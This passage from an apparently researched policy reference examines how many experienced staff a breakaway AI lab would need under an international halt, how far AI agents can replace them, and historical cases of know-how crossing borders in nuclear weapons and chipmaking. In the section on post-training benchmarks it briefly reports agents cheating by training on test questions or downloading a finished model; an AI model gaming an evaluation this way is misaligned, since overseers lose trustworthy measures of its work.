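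This reference's estimate of 13 to 46 experienced people is therefore probably the number a lab needs to be quick and avoid expensive mistakes. DeepSeek's experience suggests that a lab without them could still succeed if it had the chips and could afford to train several smaller models first. Most of V3's team had also built V2 seven months earlier, so by then DeepSeek had plenty of experienced people of its own.

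### What would differ for a breakaway lab

DeepSeek took 17 months from its founding to release V3, and it spent much of that time learning to build larger and larger models. The founders of a breakaway lab could skip some of those steps because they would already know things DeepSeek had to learn, such as which ideas fail at scale, and some of them would have seen a training run many times larger than V3's.

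A team rebuilding a frontier lab abroad might have far less to draw on than DeepSeek had in China. The researchers on DeepSeek's papers had links to 368 Chinese institutions, and 53 of these researchers had worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences or one of its institutes. DeepSeek could recruit from thousands of graduates who already spoke the language and lived in the country. It could also hire from several nearby companies doing the same work, though it lost people to them too. China also has large cloud companies, firms that prepare training data, and chipmakers that can supply part of what export controls block.

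Few other countries have all of this, and the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would include China. A breakaway lab would probably have to operate in a smaller country, with few local engineers who had trained a large model. Its founders would have to spend part of their time teaching, and they could not easily bring in more veterans if member governments restricted travel. The lab would find it much harder to grow its staff as DeepSeek did, from 86 authors to nearly 300 researchers and engineers in a little over two years.

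## How far AI agents can replace experienced staff

A breakaway lab in a small country might find few engineers to teach, but it could use AI agents, which are models that run commands, write and test code, and work for hours with little supervision. The leading labs already use them to build new models. Agents have learned from much of the published literature, so they can replace some know-how. For example, an engineer who has never seen a loss spike can ask an agent for the likely causes, then have it search the logs and try a fix. Agents can supply a good part of the knowledge Collins calls relational, if someone has published it.

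Researchers at OpenAI seem to be asking AI agents what they used to ask colleagues. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that several teams that held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. But OpenAI's agents can read the company's code and records, which a breakaway lab would not have.

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), which tested how well models predict the results of training runs, gives a rough idea of how much records of past runs help. In a pilot with about 50 questions, providing the full curves of two to five related runs cut Claude Opus 5's error by 24% and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 44%. Without those curves, an agent that could search the web did no better than a model answering in one go. Founders can remember which ideas failed, but they can't memorise thousands of curves, so their agents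 would have little data to work from until the lab had done its own runs.

### Which parts of a training run agents handle

The most detailed breakdown by task comes from a small Chinese project. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a model with 7.4 billion weights that nine core contributors and 13 others trained from scratch with the help of agents. Assuming six operations per weight per token, the training took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of the cap in the draft agreement.

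The nine core contributors rated how independently agents could do 11 kinds of work, from 1 (the AI helps with single steps) to 5 (the AI also chooses the research aims). They agreed on 4 for deployment and for running and monitoring experiments, 2 for designing the architecture and the learning algorithms, and 3 for everything else. Only one of the 99 individual ratings was a 5. Agents started training jobs, read the logs of those that failed and changed the settings without help. They also worked out how data moved through the storage cluster and sped up training by changing how the software loaded it. The ratings are the team's opinions of its own methods, and a model this small is far easier to train than a frontier one.

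Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes similar strengths at a much larger scale. A routine software upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible. The search took about two hours, and Anthropic thinks a person would have needed two or three days. Finding the torch.sum bug in GPT-4.5 required the same kind of patient searching.

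Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that these figures depend on how slow the original code was and don't predict savings in real training.

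Agents are worse at deciding what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice and asked models what they would have done. A copy of Claude that knew how each session ended judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. An agent could therefore give a useful second opinion on whether to stop a run that looks wrong, but a lab would still want someone who usually gets that decision right.

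### The companies' figures about themselves

Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. The share doesn't show who decided what to write, and writing code is only part of a lab's work. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, an increase that the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

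In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was four times as much, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assesses an Anthropic risk report, also points to METR's research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

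Anthropic's other headline figure is that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that the share was 26% in August 2026 and under 1% in February. "Leads" means that the AI can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at this level or the one below it, at which the AI does large pieces under close direction, and no area was fully autonomous. Anthropic worked this out from Slack messages and other internal documents, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

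A single company-wide percentage doesn't show which jobs could be done without experienced staff. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) similarly argues that an overall share can hide whole lines of research in which AI leads every task. OpenAI reports success rates for each kind of task but not levels of automation, so the two companies' figures can't be compared.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 workdays of agent time for each workday of their own,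 but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

Both companies sell the agents they are describing, so it matters what outsiders have found.

### Good engineers, poor researchers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and separate credits for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions, giving one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

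The agents did all the engineering, including repairing crashing GPU machines and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Instead, the agents failed on judgement. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small, weak tests. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went much the same way.

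Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research like this rather than on improving a fixed score. A breakaway lab rebuilding an existing model would mostly be improving a fixed score. But it would still have to decide which small trials to trust, and agents that abandon an idea after one weak test would make the mistake that de-risking runs are meant to prevent.

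Agents' scores on fixed tests rose a great deal during 2026. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gave agents ten hours on one chip to post-train small models. The best agent averaged 23.2% across the tests, well behind the finished versions the models' developers had released. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model.

By October, *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had reported a much stronger result. Four Claude Opus 5.5 agents, each with eight GPUs, spent 104 hours post-training Qwen3-4B-Base, a raw model from Alibaba with 4 billion weights. The researchers gave them no advice and no stronger model to use as a teacher.

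| Model | Six tests the agents could use | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Raw model | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| After the agents' post-training | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| Alibaba's own finished version | 66.5 | 47.9 |

The agents had no information about the hidden tests, so they can't have trained for them. The project, which cost about $12,000, is strong evidence that agents can do the routine part of post-training, at least on a small model.

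However, the agents reached that result by combining known methods, and much of the public data they used for training came from other companies' stronger models. All four agents chose the same dataset within the first hour. They noticed when examples were too long or in the wrong format, but rarely checked whether the answers in them were right. They also relied on software that ran their jobs, stored the results and kept them from accessing the tests. Zhou and colleagues say that without it an agent spends hours debugging the training system. Someone at a breakaway lab would have to build that software first.

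*Infrathon* (2026) introduces 25 long tasks in speeding up AI hardware and software, because earlier tests had not shown whether agents can handle such work over 12 to 24 hours. Nobody has published a comparable test on thousands of chips.

### Two models of a smaller team

How much all this would shrink a breakaway lab depends on what agents do for the people who use them. They might multiply the output of each expert, or they might let non-experts do expert work. With W as the number of experienced people a lab needs without agents, and E as the number it needs with them, the two possibilities are:

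multiplying experts: E = W ÷ m

replacing experts: E = W − p × N

Here m is how many times more work each expert does with agents, N is the number of other staff, and p is the share of an expert's work that one of those staff can do with an agent's help.

The low case of the staffing estimate has 13 experienced people and 26 others. If agents double each expert's output, the lab needs 6.5 experts. It also needs 6.5 if agents instead let each of the other 26 do a quarter of an expert's work. If agents become twice as helpful, the lab needs 3.25 experts if they quadruple each expert's output, but none if they let each of the others do half an expert's work. Agents that only multiply experts' output can't remove the need for experts, because without experts there is no output to multiply.

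In practice it needs more than 3.25 experts, because their skills differ. The table rounds up separately for each of the six functions, so the first model always has at least one person per function.

| Assumption | Experienced people, low case | Experienced people, high case |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 13 | 46 |
| Agents double each expert's output | 9 | 24 |
| Agents quadruple each expert's output | 6 | 14 |
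| Other staff with agents replace experts everywhere except pre-training and post-training | 6 | 22 |
| Other staff with agents replace experts everywhere | 0 | 0 |

If agents make experts more productive, they can also take over much of the routine work, so the lab might need little more than a dozen veterans. If agents replace the experts instead, the lab still needs most of its 26 other staff to direct the agents. An agreement that monitored a few hundred key researchers could stop a lab of veterans but would miss a lab of ordinary engineers.

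The best evidence on which model is closer to the truth comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent. Claude rated how well each user seemed to understand the task. Novices reached a result that could be confirmed from the session record, such as code that passed its tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate to expert. Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

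This suggests that agents can replace an expert with a competent person but not with a beginner. Each instruction from an expert also led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice, so agents multiply expertise to some extent as well. But most of these sessions were ordinary office and software work, where a failed attempt has minor consequences. The study also depends on Claude's reading of the transcripts and can't show whether anyone used the results.

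Experienced staff can also help people they never meet by writing down what they know for AI agents to use. In *AutoTrainess* (2026), agents were consistently better at post-training when researchers gave them written instructions and tools based on human experience of planning, data, training and evaluation. But experience doesn't help every model. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), Li, Yang and colleagues found that experience carried over from other tasks raised the average score of DeepSeek's V4 Pro by 0.093 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.017.

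The evidence best fits the fourth row of the table. Competent engineers with agents could probably cover data, systems, evaluation and cluster operations, but the lab would still want people who had led pre-training and post-training before. That would mean about six veterans for a lab of Trinity Large's size. The high case's figure of 22 is much less certain, because it assumes that agents can help run a cluster of tens of thousands of chips.

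### Getting agents and running them

Claude did most of the impressive work described above, and Anthropic could refuse to serve a breakaway lab, as it already refuses to sell to China. A lab that lost access would have to run open-weight agents, which are some months behind.

The handicap looks modest on existing tests. Li and colleagues gave seven models 36 long AI engineering tasks, with three attempts at each. A score of 0 meant no improvement on a deliberately weak starting program, and 1 meant matching an expert's solution. The best closed model, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 0.739, and GLM-5.2, an open model, averaged about 0.68. When only the best of the three attempts counted, they scored 0.790 and 0.757. GLM-5.2 also cost about a third as much per task. A lab with open agents could therefore make up some of the difference by trying each task several times and keeping the best result,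 if it could tell which was best.

All seven models did worst at writing low-level code for Nvidia's chips, and they also differed most from one another on this task. A lab with an odd mix of smuggled chips would need this skill. Only three of the 252 best solutions counted as new methods, but a lab copying an existing model has less need for new methods.

Agents also take up chips that the lab could otherwise use for training. OpenAI's median researcher uses more than $600 worth of agent time a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth use more than $7,000. If all 39 people in the low case used $600 a day, the total would be $23,400, which at $2 per chip-hour would pay for about 490 chips running day and night, or 16% of the lab's 3,000. At $7,000 each, the agents would need about 5,700 chips, nearly twice what the lab has. The real numbers would be lower, because customer prices presumably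 include a profit. Even so, a small lab could not use agents as freely as OpenAI does.

Agents also help more with thinking of experiments than with running them. OpenAI's researchers each ran a record number of experiments in August 2026, but OpenAI says its computing power had also grown a lot. At a breakaway lab with a fixed number of chips, the agents' experiments would soon have to wait for free chips.

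### Agents also speed up the labs being chased

Agents would not close the gap between leading labs and followers if they helped the leaders more, and there are reasons to expect that they do. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that more than 30,000 agents were working inside Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. Some of the best agents are also not for sale. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a document the company published that August, mentions a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that Anthropic was keeping for internal use.

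AI agents could make it much harder for a breakaway lab to catch up if they speed up the leading labs more. In the toy calculation from the first section, the frontier moves at speed 1 and the breakaway lab at 1.5, so the lab closes a 12-month gap in 24 months. If agents made the leading labs 60% faster and the breakaway lab only 20% faster, those speeds would rise to 1.6 and 1.8, and closing the gap would take 60 months. If an agreement had stopped the frontier, agents would help the breakaway lab a little, letting it close the gap in just under seven months instead of eight.

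The leaders' use of agents before a halt could still hurt a breakaway lab, because departing staff may know less about the details of their own systems. One Anthropic employee said in 2026 that they had not written any code for about five months, and another described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". Someone who helped write GPT-4.5's training software could write something like it again from memory. An engineer who spent 2026 supervising agents may know just as well what to build, but the details would be in code and logs that stay with her old employer.

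## How know-how crossed borders in other technologies, and what states did to stop it

An engineer who leaves a lab without its code and logs is in much the same position as the British physicists who came home from Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, in the 1940s. They remembered a great deal about the atomic bomb but had to leave the written records behind. Soviet physicists, by contrast, got documents from spies but no experienced colleagues. Laser builders and chipmakers have also tried to copy work that others kept to themselves.

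The table describes eight such cases. For comparison, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, took about three years.

| Case | What the newcomers lacked | What carried the know-how | People | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British atomic bomb | American help and records, after 1946 | Over 20 scientists back from Los Alamos | Over 1,000 on weapons by early 1952 | 5 years (1947–52) |
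| Soviet atomic bomb | Any contact with the American designers | Documents from spies | 70 requested for the design centre, many times more in the end | 4 years (1945–49) |
| Livermore, a second American bomb laboratory | Easy contact with Los Alamos staff | Los Alamos's written records and a few experienced people | About 40 in the core group at first | 2½ years to a successful test (1952–55) |
| Nth Country Experiment (American) | All secret material | Public sources only | 3 | About 2½ years, for a design on paper |
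| TEA laser | Details that rival labs kept back | Visits and phone calls | Small research teams | Varied by lab |
| Sapphire measurement | Techniques nobody had written down | Visits between Moscow and Glasgow | A handful | About 20 years, but only one after the visits began |
| Advanced chips at SMIC (Chinese) | The newest machines and TSMC's secrets | Engineers from TSMC | About 2,000 engineers | About 5 years (2017–22) |
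| Chinese EUV chip-printing machine | The machine itself | Former ASML staff and parts of older machines | Undisclosed | Prototype by 2025, no working chips by the end of that year |

### Atomic bombs

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the nuclear cases to ask how much of the knowledge was tacit, in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. Their chapter in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* covers the history, including how badly the Americans misjudged their own task.

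In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer wrote that three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the atomic bomb. The first plans for Los Alamos, the laboratory he later directed, had room for 43 people, five of them secretaries. Less than three years later it had about 3,000 technical staff. The physicists were mostly right about the physics, but they did not foresee how much engineering it would take to make the parts and get them to work together. Estimates of how few people could rebuild a frontier lab may be too low for the same reason, although they can be based on teams that have already trained large models.

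Britain began its own atomic bomb project in 1947, after the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended the wartime partnership. Staff who had worked at Los Alamos wrote a manual from memory, intending to copy the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. One of them, the German refugee Klaus Fuchs, remembered the work especially well because he had been reporting it to Soviet intelligence. But the group had not worked on every part of the bomb, and they often knew what a finished component should be like without knowing how to make it. They also had to repeat experiments because the detailed results were still in America.

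In 1944 planners expected Britain's whole atomic research establishment, including reactors, to need fewer than 400 staff. By early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers. The team also changed the design twice, so the bomb was not the copy they had intended to build.

The Nuclear Museum lists Fuchs, Donald Maclean and Guy Burgess among the Soviet spies inside the British project. According to Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Fuchs handed over a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design in June 1945. Soviet physicists decided to copy it with Stalin's full support, but still took slightly longer than the Americans had. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, said later that his staff had to do all the same calculations and experiments. From the documents they mainly learned which approach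 worked, so they could pursue fewer alternatives at once.

Britain had more than 20 experienced people and took five years to develop a nuclear weapon, while the Soviet Union had none and took four. France, which apparently had neither documents nor experienced designers, also took five years, and China took about nine. So the number of experienced people doesn't predict how long a country took. One reason is that each country also had to build an industry to produce nuclear material, and MacKenzie says there is no way of knowing how long the design work alone would have taken. Urgency and money also differed. For example, other parts of the British government were slow to release skilled staff for the project.

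Livermore is closer to a breakaway lab that already has chips, because the US government supplied its nuclear material. It opened in September 1952, and staff with clearance could read anything Los Alamos had written down. But few of them had designed a weapon, and the two laboratories were on bad terms. Livermore's first two tests failed in 1953, its third was disappointing in 1954, and its first success came in March 1955.

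These failures may have had more to do with Livermore deliberately trying a new kind of design than with inexperience, since the first tests by other countries all seem to have worked. This is an argument for a breakaway lab to copy the old frontier model closely before trying anything original.

Livermore also ran the Nth Country Experiment in the 1960s to learn how easily another country could design a bomb. Three physicists with recent doctorates and no weapons experience worked only from public sources. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory's experts thought would probably have worked, but nobody built it. The countries that did build bombs needed thousands of people.

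Getting a finished design from another country didn't remove the practical work either. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan a tested nuclear weapon design. One of them remarked that a "cookbook design doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try," and officials said Pakistan still needed several years to master the design.

### A laser and a crystal

In the early 1970s Harry Collins, the sociologist who later distinguished the kinds of tacit knowledge, followed laboratories that were trying to build the TEA laser, a new type of gas laser developed in Canada. Nobody succeeded using only published information. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in touch with someone who had built one, and talking to a go-between who understood the laser but had not built one did not help. The scientists often withheld some of what they knew from competitors.

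*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a much longer delay. Q measures how long a crystal keeps vibrating once set ringing. For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University had reported values up to 400 million for sapphire. Physicists elsewhere wanted such crystals for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors, but none could measure more than about 50 million, and some doubted the Russian results.

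In the summer of 1998, a team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and then one of the Russians spent a week in Glasgow, but they didn't measure a high Q in either place. The visitor left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow team spent three weeks trying 20 ways of suspending it. When they wrote to him about their poor results, he checked his notebook and found that this crystal was not as good as he had said. He returned in 1999 with another one, and after a week's work the team measured a Q of over 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford without any Russian present.

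The visits took about three weeks in total, compared with 20 years of failure. The Glasgow scientists had also come to trust the Russians within days of working with them, and that trust kept them trying for a year without a single high value. Founders who had seen a method work at their old lab would have the same reason to keep trying when their first attempts failed.

Collins lists five kinds of knowledge that people can pass on by working together. One is "unrecognized knowledge", which an expert uses without realising it matters. A newcomer can pick it up by copying the expert's habits. A breakaway lab might lose some of this knowledge even if it hired the right people. For example, an engineer may believe her settings kept a training run stable when the real reason was a data filter maintained by another team that stayed behind.

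### Chipmaking

Chipmaking resembles AI more closely than bomb-making does, because companies hold most of the know-how and engineers carry it with them when they change jobs. In 2003 TSMC sued SMIC, now China's largest contract chipmaker, alleging that SMIC had hired more than 100 TSMC employees and asked some of them to bring trade secrets. SMIC settled for $175 million in 2005. After a jury found against it in a second case, it agreed in 2009 to pay another $200 million and give TSMC shares in SMIC.

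The best-known individual is Liang Mong-song, a former research director at TSMC. He left in 2009 and later joined Samsung, and in 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working at Samsung until the end of that year. In 2017 he moved to SMIC as joint chief executive. He wrote in 2020 that he had led 2,000 engineers in advancing SMIC's technology from the 28-nanometre to the 7-nanometre generation in about three years. In 2022 outside analysts found 7-nanometre chips made by SMIC in a product on sale, about four years after TSMC began making such chips in volume.

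Liang's experience probably saved SMIC years, but SMIC already had factories, thousands of staff and foreign machines. HSMC, a new chipmaker in Wuhan, relied more heavily on recruiting and did much worse. Nikkei Asia reported in 2020 that HSMC and another new Chinese chipmaker had together hired more than 100 veterans from TSMC. HSMC ran out of money, and the local government took it over that year. HSMC dismissed its staff in early 2021 without having made any chips commercially. It failed even though it had more veterans than the 46 experienced people in the high case of this reference's staffing estimate, so experienced people are not enough without steady funding and equipment.

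ASML's most advanced machines print chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch government has never allowed the company to sell one to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype in Shenzhen, using parts from older ASML machines. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. Chinese officials wanted chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took about 18 years to go from its first prototype to chips on sale. If the Chinese team meets either date, it will be much faster than ASML was, partly because it knows that the design works.

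ASML and TSMC could do little about former staff abroad. ASML won an $845 million judgment in California against a company founded by former employees, but the company went bankrupt. Taiwan has since made it a crime to pass on key technologies to foreign powers, with prison terms of up to 12 years. In 2025 prosecutors there charged three people over secrets from TSMC's newest process.

### Can a technology be uninvented?

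MacKenzie and Spinardi think nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented. If designing them depends on judgement that people learn by working beside experienced designers, that judgement disappears when the last designers die without having trained successors. Textbooks would survive, but anyone who wanted bombs again would have to repeat much of the original work.

"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" bases its account of modern weapons mainly on interviews with American designers. They had some of the world's fastest computers and programs of up to a million lines, but still relied on judgement to decide which results to trust. New designers needed about five years to become useful and up to ten to be fully trained. By one account, there were only about 50 good designers in the late 1980s. One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a secret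 textbook and found that he couldn't.

The United States paused nuclear tests for three years from 1958, and some senior staff left towards the end. The remaining designers increasingly trusted their computer programs because they had no tests to check them against. When testing resumed, an explosion showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected their weapons.

MacKenzie gives several reasons not to take the argument too far. People would know that the bomb was possible, which alone makes a project easier to justify. They could learn some of the skills elsewhere, especially in the nuclear power industry. They might also manage with a crude weapon, which needs less judgement than the refined designs the interviewees worked on. Equipment that early programmes had to invent can now be bought, although Iraq bought a great deal of it and still had no bomb by 1991, partly because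 it lacked skilled staff.

Some of the witnesses also had an interest in stressing tacit knowledge, because they were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests, and a ban looks more dangerous if judgement fades without testing. MacKenzie replies that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge.

The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, and the evidence since then is mixed on whether weapons know-how fades without testing. Gusterson (2005) describes weapons scientists using simulations to train a new generation to maintain bombs they cannot test. Some designers were so unsure of their judgement that even a new glue in an old weapon worried them. But the laboratories kept a workforce with the relevant skills, which a country that gave up its weapons would not do.

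The United States almost completely lost the ability to make a material for its W76 warhead, code-named Fogbank, but recovered it within a few years. When officials wanted to renew the warhead in the 2000s, hardly anyone who could make Fogbank was still on staff, and few records of the process survived. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, reported in 2009 that the problem had cost $69 million to address. Engineers eventually discovered that the original product had depended on an impurity that the new factory was removing. Nobody had known that the impurity mattered, which makes this a good example of Collins's unrecognised knowledge.

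Ritchie (2023) argues in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that giving up nuclear weapons for good means dismantling the whole system around them, including materials, institutions and the meaning people attach to the weapons, as well as letting tacit knowledge fade. On that view, losing the skills would not make disarmament permanent if the factories and the political reasons for having bombs remained.

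### Would AI know-how fade under a halt?

Under an AI halt like the one Scher and colleagues propose, companies would continue to run their existing models on large clusters, so engineers would still practise finding faulty chips and keeping software working. With approval, labs could also train models on nearly as much compute as was used to train Trinity Large.

Skills that only very large runs teach, such as judging whether an odd result will matter at full scale, would fade. Researchers might also become overconfident, as the bomb designers did. Under a halt, they could fit scaling laws to small runs for years without checking them against a large one. The first breakaway lab to try a large run could then find that some of its founders' beliefs were wrong.

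The number of experienced people would also shrink. Suppose 300 people today could lead a frontier run, and that each year a fixed share of those left retire, die or get too far out of practice. The table shows how long it would take for their number to fall below 46, the figure in the high staffing case, and below 13, the figure in the low one.

| Assumption | Years until fewer than 46 remain | Years until fewer than 13 remain |
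|---|---|---|
| 10% lost each year | 18 | 30 |
| 20% lost each year | 9 | 15 |
| 10% lost each year, and only one in ten would ever join a breakaway lab | Already below | 8 |

These rates are guesses, but they suggest that a short halt would shrink the pool of recruits only slightly unless most people refused to join. After a decade or two, a breakaway lab might have trouble finding enough people to meet even the low estimate.

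However, losing a skill sets a lab back by no more than the time it takes to relearn it, and AI skills seem quick to learn. A bomb designer needed five to ten years of training, while Arcee's staff learned to train a large model in about six months and DeepSeek went from its founding to V3 in 17 months. Both companies learned from a field that was still publishing, but a lab that started ten years into a halt would have the same papers, software and open models. It would probably need a year or two of practice runs.

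AI agents would reduce the loss further. A retired bomb designer took much of his judgement with him, but a company that keeps its logs can have agents search them for advice. A breakaway lab's agents would have no such logs and, like Collins's go-between, might know only what others have written about a technique. But they could try the technique themselves, at least on a small scale.

### China's controls on people, models and code

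China's government has gone further than any other to try to keep AI know-how inside its borders. It has long controlled the travel of nuclear scientists and executives of state companies. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported that by May 2026 some people at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval for any trip abroad. Officials choose people based on their importance to the country, not only their rank or employer. The Straits Times relied on unnamed sources, who could not say how many people the rules cover.

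Manus, which makes AI agents, was the case that alarmed Beijing most. The company started in Wuhan and moved its registration to Singapore in 2025 to get around American limits on investment in Chinese AI. Meta bought it for $2 billion, but in April 2026 the Chinese authorities ordered the two companies to undo the deal. Despite the move to Singapore, the authorities could still reach the founders, and they barred two of them from leaving China during the investigation. Hindustan Times reports that Manus then promised to operate independently and build products for the Chinese market.

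After the Manus case, the Chinese government told AI companies to ask permission before raising Western money, in addition to the export ban on frontier models and source code. Under rules that took effect on 15 September 2026, officials can stop citizens they judge to be a danger to the country's "industrial or technological security" from leaving, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Soon afterwards, Hindustan Times' *Spouses, children of key Chinese AI talent will need permission to travel* reported that close relatives of key executives also needed approval, even for short trips.

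These measures seem to have made some people more reluctant to return. Recent arrivals in Singapore told reporters that the restrictions on relatives were one reason they would not go back. Founders now move more discreetly, often through companies that also have non-Chinese founders. There are also commercial reasons to stay abroad. Shares in MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) have fallen by 91% and 85% from their highs in 2026, and one company registered in Singapore thinks American investors would value it at ten to 15 times what Chinese investors would. Engineers with global ambitions may now go abroad earlier in their careers, according to the Straits Times.

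An exit ban can keep people the government already knows are important in the country, but it gives everyone else a reason to leave before they are added to the list. The ban would still hinder a breakaway lab, which needs the people on the list most. However, the evidence about who leaves is anecdotal.

*Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021), a survey conducted before these controls, asked researchers with papers at two leading AI conferences which countries they had more than a 25% chance of moving to within three years. Of those living outside the United States, 58% named it, followed by 35% for Britain and 28% for Canada. Of those who took their first degree in China, 53% named China, but far fewer of the others did. The main attraction was professional opportunity, which 91% of respondents called important.

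Most of the popular destinations would probably be under pressure to join an agreement, which would leave a breakaway lab in a country few researchers had considered. But under a halt, that lab might offer the only chance to do frontier work. The survey is a weak guide here because it was conducted in 2019, only 17% of the people invited responded, and most respondents would not have worked at a frontier lab.

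### American law on secrets and foreigners

To protect technology, the United States punishes the theft of secrets and restricts what companies may share with foreigners, but it does not generally stop its own citizens from travelling. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government can bring up to 15 years in prison. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. While starting a company in China, he had copied more than a thousand files about Google's AI chips and the software that links them into supercomputers.

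Prosecutors could prove the case because Ding left a trail of copied files. Trade-secret law lets an engineer take her general skill and experience to any employer. A specific secret remains protected even if she memorises it, but proving that she used it would be difficult, especially in a country that refused to cooperate. The law would therefore make it legally risky for people joining a breakaway lab to take code and data, but it would not restrict most of their know-how.

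Export rules cover some of that know-how because they apply to "technology" as well as goods. If a company in California shows a controlled technical process to a Chinese engineer on its staff, American law treats this as an export to China, known as a deemed export, and the company may need a licence. The rules exempt published information and most basic university research. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended export controls to the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration withdrew the rule before companies had to comply.

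This kind of rule can bar a foreign engineer from a particular system, but she keeps what she has already learned. If her employer finds licences too much trouble, it may move her to other work, which would give her more reason to leave.

### Limits on research itself

A halt could also make the know-how harder to create. The draft by Scher and colleagues would forbid research into cheaper training, more capable AI, and ways to train models on scattered or consumer hardware. US Senator Josh Hawley proposed a narrower ban in January 2025 that would have stopped Americans from doing AI research with Chinese institutions, but Congress did not pass it.

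Such limits conflict with freedom of speech, as the American government found in 1979 when it went to court to stop The Progressive, a left-wing magazine, from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The case drew attention to the article and led officials to confirm some of its guesses. During the case, a student working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a secret report on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos. Officials had declassified it by mistake. The government lost interest in the case once others had published similar material.

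Computer code also has some protection as speech. In the 1990s a mathematician, Daniel Bernstein, challenged American export rules that required a licence to publish encryption software. An appeals court agreed in 1999 that his source code was speech. It later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing.

Supporters of a research ban can reply that governments already forbid some experiments without banning ideas. Many countries outlaw human cloning, for example, and a government could ban training runs above a certain size without stopping anyone from writing about them. This reply works well for large experiments but less well for research on efficiency, much of which consists of mathematics and small trials.

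The boundary between banned and permitted research would also be hard to draw. A faster way of multiplying matrices speeds up AI training, weather forecasts and medical scans. An agency could publish a list of banned topics and license exceptions, but scientists near the boundary might avoid legitimate work rather than risk prosecution.

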